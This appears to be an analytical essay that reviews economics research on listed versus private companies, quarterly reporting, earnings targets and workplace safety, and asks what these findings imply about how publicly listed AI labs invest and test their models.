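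*Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) found the opposite pattern in US natural gas drilling, where listed and private companies sell at the same prices and have similar costs and technology. Across 74,670 projects, private companies' drilling responded 60% less to changes in the gas price. The two groups drilled about equally when prices were low, but listed companies drilled more when prices were high and new wells were most profitable.

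Shale gas discoveries provided a sharper test, because shale wells need much more capital than ordinary ones. Listed companies increased their drilling in the affected counties by 80.5%, while private companies on average didn't increase theirs. Private owners of shale tracts often sold them, 63% of the time to listed companies and only 5% of the time to other private ones. Eleven of the twelve private companies that went public after the discoveries said they needed better access to capital for shale drilling.

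Gilje and Taillard conclude that listed companies drilled more because they could raise the money. Wasteful drilling is a less likely explanation, because wasteful managers would probably have drilled too much when prices were low as well. Listed companies' share prices also rose when they bought gas assets from private companies, which suggests that investors welcomed the deals.

More recent evidence from the oil industry shows that the effect of being listed can change. *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry* (Song, 2025) examined about 356,000 wells drilled between 2010 and 2023. Listed and private companies responded similarly to oil prices until prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015. From 2016, a $1 rise in the oil price went with a 2.9% increase in drilling by private companies, compared with 1.5% by listed ones.

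By then, shareholders in oil and gas producers wanted companies to return cash to them instead of drilling more wells. Over the 2010s, an investment in these producers grew by just 19%, while one in the S&P 500 tripled. Song used a language model to classify 15,000 analysts' reports, and found that analysts had become less favourable towards higher spending and that share prices moved with the tone of their comments. In a 2022 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, most oil and gas executives named shareholder pressure as the main reason listed companies were reluctant to invest.

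Song also offers an explanation unrelated to short-termism, which is that large producers may hold back on drilling when prices are high because drilling more would push up the cost of rigs and crews. But the reactions of analysts and share prices suggest that investors at least helped to limit drilling.

Investors first rewarded listed oil companies for expanding and later for holding back, much as in Aghion and Stein's model, where the switch is from growth to margins. A listed AI lab could likewise build faster than private rivals while investors reward growth, and more slowly than them once investors want cash. The falls in Meta's and SpaceX's share prices in October 2026 suggest that investors in AI can change their minds too.

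Listed companies compare more favourably on research spending. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, used tax returns from a representative sample of US corporations. Listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research and development, relative to their assets, than similar private ones. Research and development also made up a larger share of their investment, by 7.4 percentage points. The gap was smaller when shareholders put more pressure on companies over earnings, as Stein would predict, but it didn't disappear.

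In *R&D or R vs. D?*, Driver, Kolasinski and Stanfield (2020) separated research, which explores new ideas, from development, which turns them into products. They found that listed companies spent more intensively than private ones on research as well as on innovation overall. Companies owned by private equity funds leaned towards development.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the private companies that researchers chose for comparison. Asker and colleagues cite a survey of larger private American companies in which 94% had fewer than ten shareholders and 83% were managed by their controlling shareholder. An owner who runs the company and has no plans to sell has little reason to impress anyone with this year's profit. OpenAI is also private, but it has many outside owners and has to persuade investors whenever it raises money, so listing would be a smaller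 change for it than for a family business.

How listed companies invest also depends on their size. The median listed company in Asker and colleagues' data had assets of $392 million, while the median private company had $1.2 million. Because the study matched companies by size, 71% of the matched listed companies came from the smallest tenth of all listed companies in the data. Most larger listed companies behaved the same way, but the largest tenth responded to investment opportunities even more strongly than private companies did. Anthropic and SpaceX belong with the largest companies, so the study's main finding is a poor guide to how they will invest.

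The studies also measured different things. The private companies' accounts didn't show research spending separately, so Asker and colleagues couldn't compare it directly. When they added research to the listed companies' investment, the gap in how strongly the two groups responded to opportunities shrank only a little. But a listed company that spends less on machinery and more on scientists could still look like a poor investor in their main figures. This difference in measurement can't explain the whole conflict, because Feldman and colleagues found no gap in physical investment either. For physical investment, the difference in samples may matter more. The tax data represent all US corporations, while the accounts came from accounting firms whose private clients tended to be large.

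Bernstein's results are easier to reconcile with the tax data, because a company can spend more on research and still produce less original work. The models of Stein and of Bebchuk and Stole suggest why this might happen. Shareholders can see in the accounts how much a company spends on research, but they can't easily judge how original the projects are. Managers who care about the share price therefore have a reason to keep research spending high but choose safe projects. This explanation is an inference from separate studies. Driver and colleagues' finding on research makes it less certain, although even research can explore familiar ideas.

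The need for outside money may explain why listing helps some companies more than others. In 2017 the economists Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu compared the patents of listed and private companies. In industries that depend heavily on outside finance, listed companies produced more patents than similar private ones, and their patents were more novel and of higher quality. In industries where companies can mostly fund investment from their own earnings, listed companies had no significant advantage.

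Independent AI labs resemble the companies that depend on outside finance. Anthropic and OpenAI have relied for years on investors to pay for computing power, much as gas producers needed capital for shale wells. Google DeepMind is closer to the companies that don't depend on outside finance, since Alphabet's advertising business can support it. Meta's labs were too, until Meta's spending began to exceed the cash from its operations.

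But private AI labs can raise far more than the private drillers could, as Anthropic's and DeepSeek's funding rounds show. A lack of capital therefore limits labs less before they go public than it limited private gas producers. Going public still brings in a great deal of cash at once, so labs are more likely to build faster at first, with any pressure to cut back coming later.

### From patents to model releases

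These studies are more directly relevant to spending on computing power than to the other two measures of speed. A data centre, like a gas well, is a large physical investment, and a lab must decide how many to build before it knows what they will earn. The studies don't support a general rule that listed companies build less or more than private ones.

Patents are a weaker guide to a lab's progress. A lab can improve its models through training methods that it keeps secret instead of patenting. Citations also take time to build up. Bernstein counted them for three years after the year a patent was granted, but a lab may replace a model within months. The patent results bear more on whether a listed lab will keep doing original research than on how often it will release models.

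The closest evidence on releases comes from a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. According to *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), companies introduced more innovations, and more varied ones, after going public, but these were more conservative and less groundbreaking. An AI lab that followed this pattern might release small updates more often but make fewer big advances, which could slow its progress.

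None of these studies measured how long companies tested a product before selling it. A lab that skipped two weeks of safety tests would probably have the same patents and data centres as one that didn't. Studies of workplace injuries and pollution are more relevant, because they deal with harm that a company can cause by spending less on precautions.

The AI listings of 2026 were also far larger than anything in these studies. Bernstein wrote in 2017 that American technology companies had raised more than $250 billion in IPOs since 1980. SpaceX and Anthropic together sold about $179 billion of shares in two offerings five months apart. With that much cash, the companies can wait longer before selling more shares, so in the first year or two after listing they may show little of the underinvestment that Asker and colleagues found, even if it appears once the money runs low.

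## Does reporting every quarter make managers more short-sighted?

A company listed in the United States publishes its accounts every three months, so investors judge its managers frequently. Critics often blame "quarterly reporting" for short-termism, but the term can mean the legal duty to publish results, the forecasts that companies choose to give, or the targets that analysts set.

The reporting requirement covers only what has already happened. A company files a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters and a Form 10-K after the full year. Its own forecasts of sales or earnings, called guidance, are voluntary. Analysts set their targets whether or not the company gives guidance.

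Some listed companies have resisted quarterly guidance or reporting. According to *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017), Google refused to give analysts quarterly guidance around its 2004 IPO, though it still had to file quarterly accounts. Unilever, the consumer goods company, stopped issuing quarterly reports in 2009. Its chief executive, Paul Polman, said managers no longer discussed postponing a brand's launch by a month or two to meet quarterly commitments. Porsche refused to publish quarterly figures even though this kept it out of the MDAX, a German share index (TUM School of Management, 2016).

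Regulators can easily change how often companies must report, but they have much less influence over analysts' targets. If the pressure on managers comes mostly from those targets, requiring fewer reports may not relieve it.

### What executives would give up to hit a target

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, in late 2003. Executives at 401 companies replied, a response rate of about 10%, and the main results are based on the 312 companies that identified themselves as listed. The executives had to imagine that a quarter was nearly over and their company looked likely to miss its earnings target.

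About 80% said the company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it might delay a new project, even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% said it might change its accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't easily challenge ordinary business decisions. An auditor would also find it hard to challenge a lab's decision to shorten its testing.

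Another question described a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
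| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row. The chance of going ahead drops by 21 percentage points when the project would make the company miss a quarterly target it would otherwise hit. The chance doesn't recover when the company is going to miss the target anyway, so managers don't feel free to invest even then.

Executives feared missing an earnings target because of what investors would conclude. Most companies can find an extra cent or two of earnings if they try, so investors may suspect that a company that falls a cent short has hidden problems. About 60% of the executives said that missing a target raises this suspicion, and 81% said that it creates uncertainty about the company's prospects. This is close to Stein's argument that managers inflate earnings through hidden borrowing from the future because investors already assume that they do.

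Guidance seemed to add to the pressure. When the project would cause a miss, executives at companies that gave a lot of guidance put the chance of going ahead at 56%, compared with 64% at companies that gave little. The two groups may differ in other ways, but both had the same duty to report.

About 72% of technology companies might sacrifice value by delaying a project, compared with 53% of other companies. But private companies were no more patient than listed ones, as 59% of them might delay a project, compared with 55% of listed companies. Only 46 private companies took part, so the small difference means little. Still, private companies also have budgets to meet and lenders or owners to satisfy.

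Graham and colleagues caution that surveys measure beliefs, which may not match actions, and that some executives may have repeated what they learned at business school. But few managers like to admit that they would damage their own company, so the true percentages could be higher. The survey also can't show whether reporting less often would help, because every listed American company in it already reported quarterly.

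### Natural experiments with reporting rules

A better test is to study companies that had to start reporting more often. The SEC required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had demanded quarterly reports much earlier, and the American Stock Exchange began pressing for them in 1962. Each change therefore forced some companies to report more often while similar companies already did.

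Kraft and colleagues matched 545 companies that had to report more often with 545 others of similar size in the same broad industry, nearly all of which already reported quarterly. They compared how investment changed in the two groups between the five years before the new rule and the five years after. If investment fell by three points at the affected companies and by one point at the others, they would attribute two points to the rule. A recession that hit both groups equally would not affect the estimate.

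Capital spending at the affected companies fell by 1.9% of total assets relative to the others, roughly a fifth of the 8.6% average in the study's wider sample. The drop lasted at least five years. Investment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the change, which makes it less likely that the affected companies were already in decline.

Sales growth and productivity fell along with investment. If the companies had been cutting wasteful investment, they should have produced as much as before with fewer assets. The cuts were also concentrated in industries where investments take longer to pay off, and the researchers found no similar fall in short-lived assets such as inventories. Short-termism explains this pattern better than the removal of waste does.

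Kraft and colleagues explain the effect with a model by Gigler and colleagues (2014), in which frequent reports lead investors to judge projects too early. Suppose a project costs $100 million in the first quarter and brings in $150 million in the second. Half-yearly accounts show a gain of $50 million, while quarterly accounts first show a loss of $100 million. If investors can't tell this project from an unprofitable one, the share price may fall after the first report, and a manager who cares about the price may avoid the project. A project that takes five years to pay off shows a loss at first under either timetable, but with fewer reports, investors have fewer occasions to lose patience.

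This is the strongest evidence that the reporting requirement itself matters, although it comes from a very different economy. The companies were small, with average assets of $88 million in the wider sample. The study covers spending on buildings and equipment rather than research, because research spending was missing for more than 80% of the observations. Kraft and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger today because investors and managers have become more focused on short-term share prices. But investors have many more ways to follow a company between reports than they did in 1960.

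More recent evidence comes from Britain, which from 2007 to 2014 required companies that reported every half-year to publish an interim management statement in between. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) compared companies that had to start issuing these statements with companies that had already reported quarterly by choice. The requirement had no detectable effect on capital spending, research or intangible assets. The result was the same when the paper replaced the financial crisis years with 2011 to 2013.

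The British statements were much less demanding than American quarterly accounts. Companies had to describe important events and their general financial position, but they didn't have to report sales or earnings. Only 4% of the companies forced to change reported both. In a random sample of 100 statements from 2010, 36% contained only descriptions and another 47% gave some figures but neither sales nor earnings. Analysts can't easily compare a description of trading conditions with a forecast of earnings per share, so the statements gave managers little reason to cut investment.

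That may not be the whole explanation. Nallareddy and colleagues again found no effect on investment when they looked only at companies that published sales and earnings. But this is a weak test, because very few of the companies forced to change published these figures.

The end of the British duty provides weaker evidence about investment than its introduction did. By October 2016, just 45 companies, or 9% of the sample, had stopped reporting between their half-yearly results. Their investment didn't rise, but the researchers compared only 2014 with 2015, and a company that became more patient might need longer than a year to plan and build anything.

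*The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Ernstberger, Link and colleagues, 2017) studied the same kind of statement across the European Union and did find a harmful effect. Companies forced to move from half-yearly to quarterly reporting did more "real activities manipulation", which means changing actual business decisions to improve reported results. A company might overproduce goods to lower its reported cost per unit, or delay staff training until the next quarter.

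This could be consistent with the British result, because a company can postpone small expenses without giving up a factory. Kraft and colleagues make the same distinction, and regard lasting cuts in investment as potentially more costly. For an AI lab, though, small postponements may matter a great deal. Two weeks of testing costs little compared with a data centre, so a lab could drop it without changing its annual investment.

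Nallareddy and colleagues doubt the European result. They point out that Ernstberger and colleagues took quarterly figures from a database that sometimes creates them by splitting half-yearly figures in two, and compared companies across countries that may also have differed in other ways. When Nallareddy and colleagues repeated the analysis for Britain using reporting data they collected by hand, they found no increase in manipulation. This weakens the case against brief quarterly statements but does not affect the American evidence on full accounts.

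Two other studies add a little evidence. In 2003 Singapore began to require quarterly accounts from companies worth more than S$75 million. *The effect of mandatory quarterly reporting on firm value* (Kajüter, Klassmann and Nienhaus) compared companies just above and below that threshold and found that the requirement reduced the value of small companies by 5%. The cost of preparing accounts is a much smaller burden for a company the size of Anthropic or SpaceX. *The Effect of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting on Corporate Social Performance*, a conference paper, reports a 10.6% fall in companies' social performance after seven EU countries introduced quarterly reporting. The fall came from companies that were under more pressure from investors or more likely to manage their earnings. This finding is more relevant to external harm, but it is one early result that relies on a broad measure.

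Kraft and colleagues studied a kind of report that is more relevant to American labs, while Nallareddy and colleagues studied a more relevant period. Full quarterly accounts probably make managers somewhat less willing to make investments that pay off slowly. How large the effect would be at a modern AI company is unknown.

### Research budgets and vesting shares

Earnings targets can affect research even when the reporting rules stay the same. In 2023 the economist Stephen Terry compared American companies that just met analysts' earnings forecasts with companies that just missed them. The two groups should be similar, since only a small difference in earnings separates them. But research spending grew more slowly at the companies that just met forecasts, which suggests that some of them cut research to do so. Those companies also produced less innovation afterwards. Managers who just missed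 their targets received lower pay.

Terry then built a model of the whole economy to estimate how this affects economic growth. In the model, pressure to meet targets slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 50 years, that would leave the economy about 2.5% smaller than it would otherwise be.

In Terry's model, the same pressure can benefit shareholders, because it stops managers from spending the company's money for their own benefit. The public loses because the pressure also cuts research that other companies would have built on. Shareholders therefore have little reason to remove the targets, even when the targets harm everyone else. The interests of a lab's shareholders and the public could diverge in a similar way if shareholders gained from an early release and outsiders bore most of the risk.

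Managers also have a personal reason to care about the share price when they will soon receive shares they can sell. Companies often pay executives in shares or options that vest, or become fully theirs, only after several years. In a 2017 study, Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vested. The companies also issued more positive earnings guidance in those quarters.

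This is fairly convincing because boards usually set vesting dates years in advance, so a date is unlikely to coincide with a sudden lack of good projects. The result also fits the theory closely, since a chief executive who will soon be able to sell shares puts more weight on today's price.

Anthropic's insiders are now in a similar position because a lock-up, like vesting, sets a date when people can sell, although those under a lock-up may already own their shares outright. The largest release of shares, worth about $165 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading, follows the company's results for 2026, so many insiders have a reason to want those results to look good.

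Most employees who own shares can't act on an interest in the short-term share price the way a chief executive can. An engineer doesn't set the research budget or give guidance to analysts. But engineers and managers do influence how soon a model is ready, and a tester who asks for more time may be asking colleagues to accept a lower price for their shares. The study of chief executives doesn't show that this happens, but it suggests that the months before large share releases would be a good time to look for shortened tests.

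This problem can arise without quarterly accounts or a listing. When a private lab arranges for staff to sell shares to investors, the staff have the same reason to want good news before the sale. A listing creates more opportunities to sell, though, and ties many of them to earnings reports. Companies can weaken the link by spreading out the dates on which shares vest or become saleable, so that less money depends on any one quarter.

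### The SEC's proposal for half-yearly reports

In September 2025 President Trump called for American companies to report every six months instead of every three, arguing that this would save money and let managers focus on running their businesses. The SEC (2026) proposed a rule on 5 May 2026 that would make half-yearly reporting optional. The SEC's page on the rule, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), still described it as a proposal when last updated on 31 July. By early December there were no reports that the SEC had adopted it, so listed companies still had to report quarterly.

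Under the SEC's proposal, companies that chose semiannual reporting would file one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S, plus the usual annual report. Form 10-S would require the same types of disclosure as Form 10-Q, but covering six months (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). It would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ended, depending on the type of company (Governance Intelligence, *Disclosure shake SEC proposes six monthly reporting regime*).

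The option would be open to every company that now has to file quarterly reports under the main US securities law, according to the law firm Fenwick's *SEC Releases Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* (2026). That includes Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta. A company would choose once a year by ticking a box on its annual report, and couldn't switch partway through the year. The law firm Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026) adds that a company could also choose on its Form S-1. OpenAI could therefore list as a half-yearly reporter if the rule took effect in time. Zhipu and MiniMax already report half-yearly in Hong Kong.

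Supporters, including the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defend the proposal on grounds of flexibility. They could also cite the American evidence from the 1950s and 1960s that companies invested less when they had to report more often. Half-yearly accounts would also make a short delay less visible, so a lab that postponed a launch by two weeks to finish testing would have less to explain. If a product sells steadily, two weeks of sales are about 15% of a quarter's total but only 8% of a half-year's.

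Many investors and their advisers oppose the change. In *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, Almazora (2026) reports warnings from the CFA Institute, the CFP Board and the Investment Adviser Association that it would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. In *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, Persson (2026) worries that a system with more options could make reporting less standardised, which would make companies harder to compare.

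Most investors in a survey described in Cohn's *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll* (2026) preferred to keep quarterly reports. Keep It Quarterly's campaign page *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) reports more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed. Campaigns can generate letters in bulk, so that total is better evidence of organised opposition than of what a typical investor thinks.

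Less frequent reporting could also make capital more expensive. Nallareddy and colleagues cite a 2012 study of the earlier American changes, in which Fu and colleagues found that the cost of capital fell by more than 0.6 percentage points at companies that reported more often. If this worked in reverse, a lab that switched to half-yearly reports might have to offer investors a higher return and could afford fewer data centres. It would then build more slowly even though its managers were no more patient.

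The rule may make little difference to the labs. Companies that chose half-yearly reports could still announce first- and third-quarter results, as Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* explains, and many investors would expect them to. These companies could also keep giving guidance, and analysts would still set targets for each half-year and full year.

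British companies were also free to stop reporting quarterly after 2014, but most continued. Those that stopped lost analyst coverage. People in the industry told Nallareddy and colleagues that companies kept reporting because they already had the systems to do it and feared that investors would take stopping as a sign of weak prospects. Some companies also saw quarterly reports as a chance to explain their performance in their own words, since analysts would otherwise draw conclusions from American competitors' results. If an AI lab reported only every six months, investors could similarly judge it by a rival's latest quarterly results.

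## Does pressure from investors make companies less safe?

Companies can also reach an earnings target by spending less on safety. They can postpone repairs, cut training or push staff to work faster. US regulators collect figures on injuries and toxic emissions from individual workplaces, so researchers can study whether either rises when a company is under financial pressure. These studies don't cover AI labs, but they are the closest available evidence on whether a lab would cut its testing under similar pressure.

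### Injuries and pollution near an earnings target

In 2017 the accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared injuries at American workplaces with the earnings forecasts for the companies that owned them. Their data cover 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They focused on companies that met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share. Some of these companies were in this range by chance, but the group should also include many that made a last-minute effort to avoid a miss.

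The median workplace in this group reported 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the other companies. After the researchers allowed for other differences, injury rates were still 5% to 15% higher. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) puts the gap at roughly 12%.

Harder work and lower spending both seem to contribute to injuries. Among companies that barely met their forecasts, a 10% increase in output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries. Injuries also rose as discretionary spending fell. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used this broader category.

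The gap was smaller where injuries cost companies more. This was true in heavily unionised industries, in states where insurance for injured workers is expensive, and at companies with large government contracts, since agencies can reject bidders with poor safety records. Managers under pressure apparently still take care when they can see that carelessness would cost the company money.

In 2022, Thomas, Yao, Zhang and Zhu used the same approach to study pollution. They took figures that 559 companies had reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1994 and 2018, and compared each company with itself in other years. Companies released about 15% more toxic chemicals when they met or just beat their forecasts. Releases didn't rise when companies beat their forecasts comfortably, so a busy year is unlikely to explain the increase.

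The chipmaker Texas Instruments illustrates how this could work. In 2009 it only just met its forecast and released an extra 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas. Chipmakers can temporarily switch off the equipment that removes this gas. The researchers estimate that treating less of it added about 10 cents a share to the company's pre-tax earnings, although one year's figures can't show that anyone did this on purpose.

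Emissions of lead and ozone didn't rise in the same way. The EPA monitors both in real time, while companies report most other toxic chemicals themselves, months after the year ends. A 2021 study of Chinese companies also suggests that enforcement matters. Companies that just met forecasts emitted more sulphur dioxide only if the central government owned them, perhaps because central ownership protected them from local inspectors.

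American companies with high environmental ratings polluted less on average, but their emissions rose more when they were just meeting a forecast. Thomas and colleagues suggest this is because regulators and the public are more forgiving of an occasional lapse by a company with a good record. A lab known for its caution might likewise have more room to shorten its tests, since outsiders would be slower to suspect it.

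These studies compare companies that chose different levels of effort, so they can't prove that the targets caused the harm. They also don't show that scrutiny from analysts is bad for safety overall. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies with more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where internal governance was weak, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The findings are compatible, because analysts may make a company safer in most years but still give its managers a reason to cut corners on safety when earnings are a cent short of the forecast.

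### When money is short

Companies also cut back on safety when they run short of cash. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked federal injury data to the accounts of 2,251 listed companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries were 5.6% more frequent the following year, and those serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

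This alone doesn't show that debt causes injuries, because bad managers might both borrow too much and run dangerous factories. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the US government temporarily cut the tax on profits brought home from abroad, which gave multinational companies a windfall.
- The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due just as banks stopped lending.
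- Swings in the oil price gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test included only 19 producers, but the three events affected largely different companies and all produced results in the same direction.

Companies with higher injury rates were also worth less to shareholders. Each standard deviation increase in the injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower company value. But the benefits of safety spending, such as fewer stoppages and lawsuits, come slowly, and Cohn and Wardlaw note that serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to justify the spending to investors.

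An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City in 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. Investigators found that the failure of a pressure valve contributed to the accident, and that managers had removed the valve's replacement from draft budgets in each of the two previous years because of pressure to cut costs.

Aviation offers evidence on harm to customers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher in one year was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect some airlines having managers who are better at both profits and safety.

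Rose found the strongest effect at small airlines and no clear effect at large ones. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may watch them more closely. Under either explanation, a shortage of money would be less dangerous at a company the size of Anthropic.

More recent airline data suggest that the risk comes from profit targets rather than a shortage of money. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal. For every 10% by which profits were above or below the goal, an accident was 7% less likely. This conflicts with Rose's results for airlines that were doing very badly, but it fits Caskey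 and Ozel's finding that the danger is greatest when a small saving can decide whether a company meets its target.

An IPO could therefore make a lab more or less safe. With the cash from its IPO, Anthropic doesn't need to cut testing to save money, so in this respect it may be safer than a private lab that is running out of cash. But it now has quarterly forecasts to meet, and delaying a launch would reduce that quarter's sales however much cash it has.

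### Private owners differ from one another

If pressure from the stock market makes companies less safe, private companies should be safer than listed ones. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, tested this with data on greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. After accounting for industry, location and many other differences between companies, they found that independent private companies, such as family businesses, were less likely than listed ones to pollute and to incur EPA penalties.

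But private companies with financial sponsors, mainly private equity funds, were no cleaner than listed companies. These funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them within a few years, while an independent owner may never plan to sell. This suggests that how clean a company is depends on who its owners are and what they want, rather than on whether its shares trade on an exchange.

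In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) found a similar difference between listed and private coal companies. Safety got much worse under listed ownership, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. They trace this partly to shareholders knowing less than managers, as in Stein's model, and partly to private owners' ties to the local community, which give them reasons to protect miners that distant shareholders lack.

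Those ties may help explain why Shive and Forster's result runs against a simple theory of ownership. Suppose a filter costs $10 million. A shareholder with 10% of the company pays $1 million, while one with a millionth of it pays $10, and both get the same cleaner air. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* uses this logic to predict that companies with many small shareholders will pollute less. Independent private companies usually have a few large owners, so on this theory alone they should pollute more.

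Small shareholders also need votes that count. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders don't control the company, so they couldn't make it test more even if most of them wanted to. Investors with more influence sometimes change a company's behaviour. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) found that companies reduced their emissions after environmental activist investors targeted them.

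The best evidence on what happens when a company leaves the stock market comes from private equity buyouts. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. It matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that no private equity fund had bought, and compared the four years before the buyout with the four years after.

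Before the buyouts, workplaces had 6.69 injuries a year per 100 employees. Afterwards the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 injuries, or 11% to 15%, relative to the matched workplaces. The improvement began in the second year, about when changes in equipment and training should start to show.

Cohn and colleagues also ruled out underreporting and job cuts as explanations for the drop in reported injuries. Government inspectors who arrived without warning found fewer violations, and serious ones fell by 22% to 29%. New owners did cut jobs, but mostly at the safer workplaces, and the remaining employees worked slightly longer hours on average.

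Several details suggest that short-termism had contributed to the injuries. Injury rates fell most at companies that many analysts had followed, and at those whose large investors had traded their shares often. A former executive at a private equity firm told the researchers that the firm sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years after a buyout, but "you don't have that luxury in a public environment." Injury rates didn't change when private equity funds bought companies that were already private. But that sample was small, and Cohn and colleagues call the link with short-termism speculative, because listed and private companies differ in many other ways.

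Private equity owners also had a financial reason to improve safety. Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to go public later, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. In this case, a fairly short investor horizon encouraged safety because the next buyers could check the injury record.

Private equity ownership had the opposite effect in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used the records of patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme that mainly covers older people, and found that private equity ownership increased deaths by 11%. Homes owned by private equity funds admitted healthier patients, which made their death rates look better than they should. The researchers corrected for this by using only differences in where patients went that were unrelated to their health.

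Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both fell. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase in mortality, which implied about 20,150 extra deaths over twelve years. Better Care Playbook's summary of the early findings adds that the data covered more than 12,400 for-profit nursing homes, and that private equity funds bought 1,674 of them between 2000 and 2017. Patients in the homes these funds bought were also 50% more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, which doctors generally advise against for older people.

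One likely reason for the difference is that employers have a stronger financial reason to prevent injuries than nursing homes have to prevent poor care. An injured factory worker costs the employer money through insurance, lost work and fines. Frail patients can't easily judge a nursing home or move to another one, and the government pays much of the bill whether the care is good or not. An AI lab's customers and investors are more like the nursing home's patients, because they can't easily judge its safety testing.

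None of this supports a simple claim that private labs are safer. OpenAI, with its many outside owners, is very different from a family-owned mine, and it doesn't much resemble a nursing home that a fund bought with borrowed money.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The case of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows in more detail how a company under pressure can cut back on testing. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

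In its 2020 report on the crashes, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described strong financial pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. This pressure led to extensive efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line, according to the findings reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing also reduced the hours set aside for testing cockpit systems, AirInsight reports. One of the committee's leading members said in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max* that senior managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

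The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on pressure, but also on engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness and very weak oversight by the FAA.

Boeing had been listed for decades, so the case can't show the effect of listing. Much of the pressure came from competition with Airbus, and a private aircraft maker losing orders would have felt it too, as private AI labs do when they race their rivals.

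### How far the evidence applies to AI

The injury studies can detect changes in safety because injuries are common. The average workplace in the buyout study had 448 employees, which implies about 30 injuries a year. If managers cut training and injuries rose by 15%, a company with 50 such workplaces would have about 225 more injuries in the first year. Its managers, its insurer and the safety regulator could see the increase.

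Some AI failures are common too, and labs get quick feedback on them. If a model often gives wrong answers or breaks customers' software, customers complain or leave. But the most serious worry is rare events, such as a cyberattack that uses an AI model to shut down a power grid. A lab could test too little for years without causing one.

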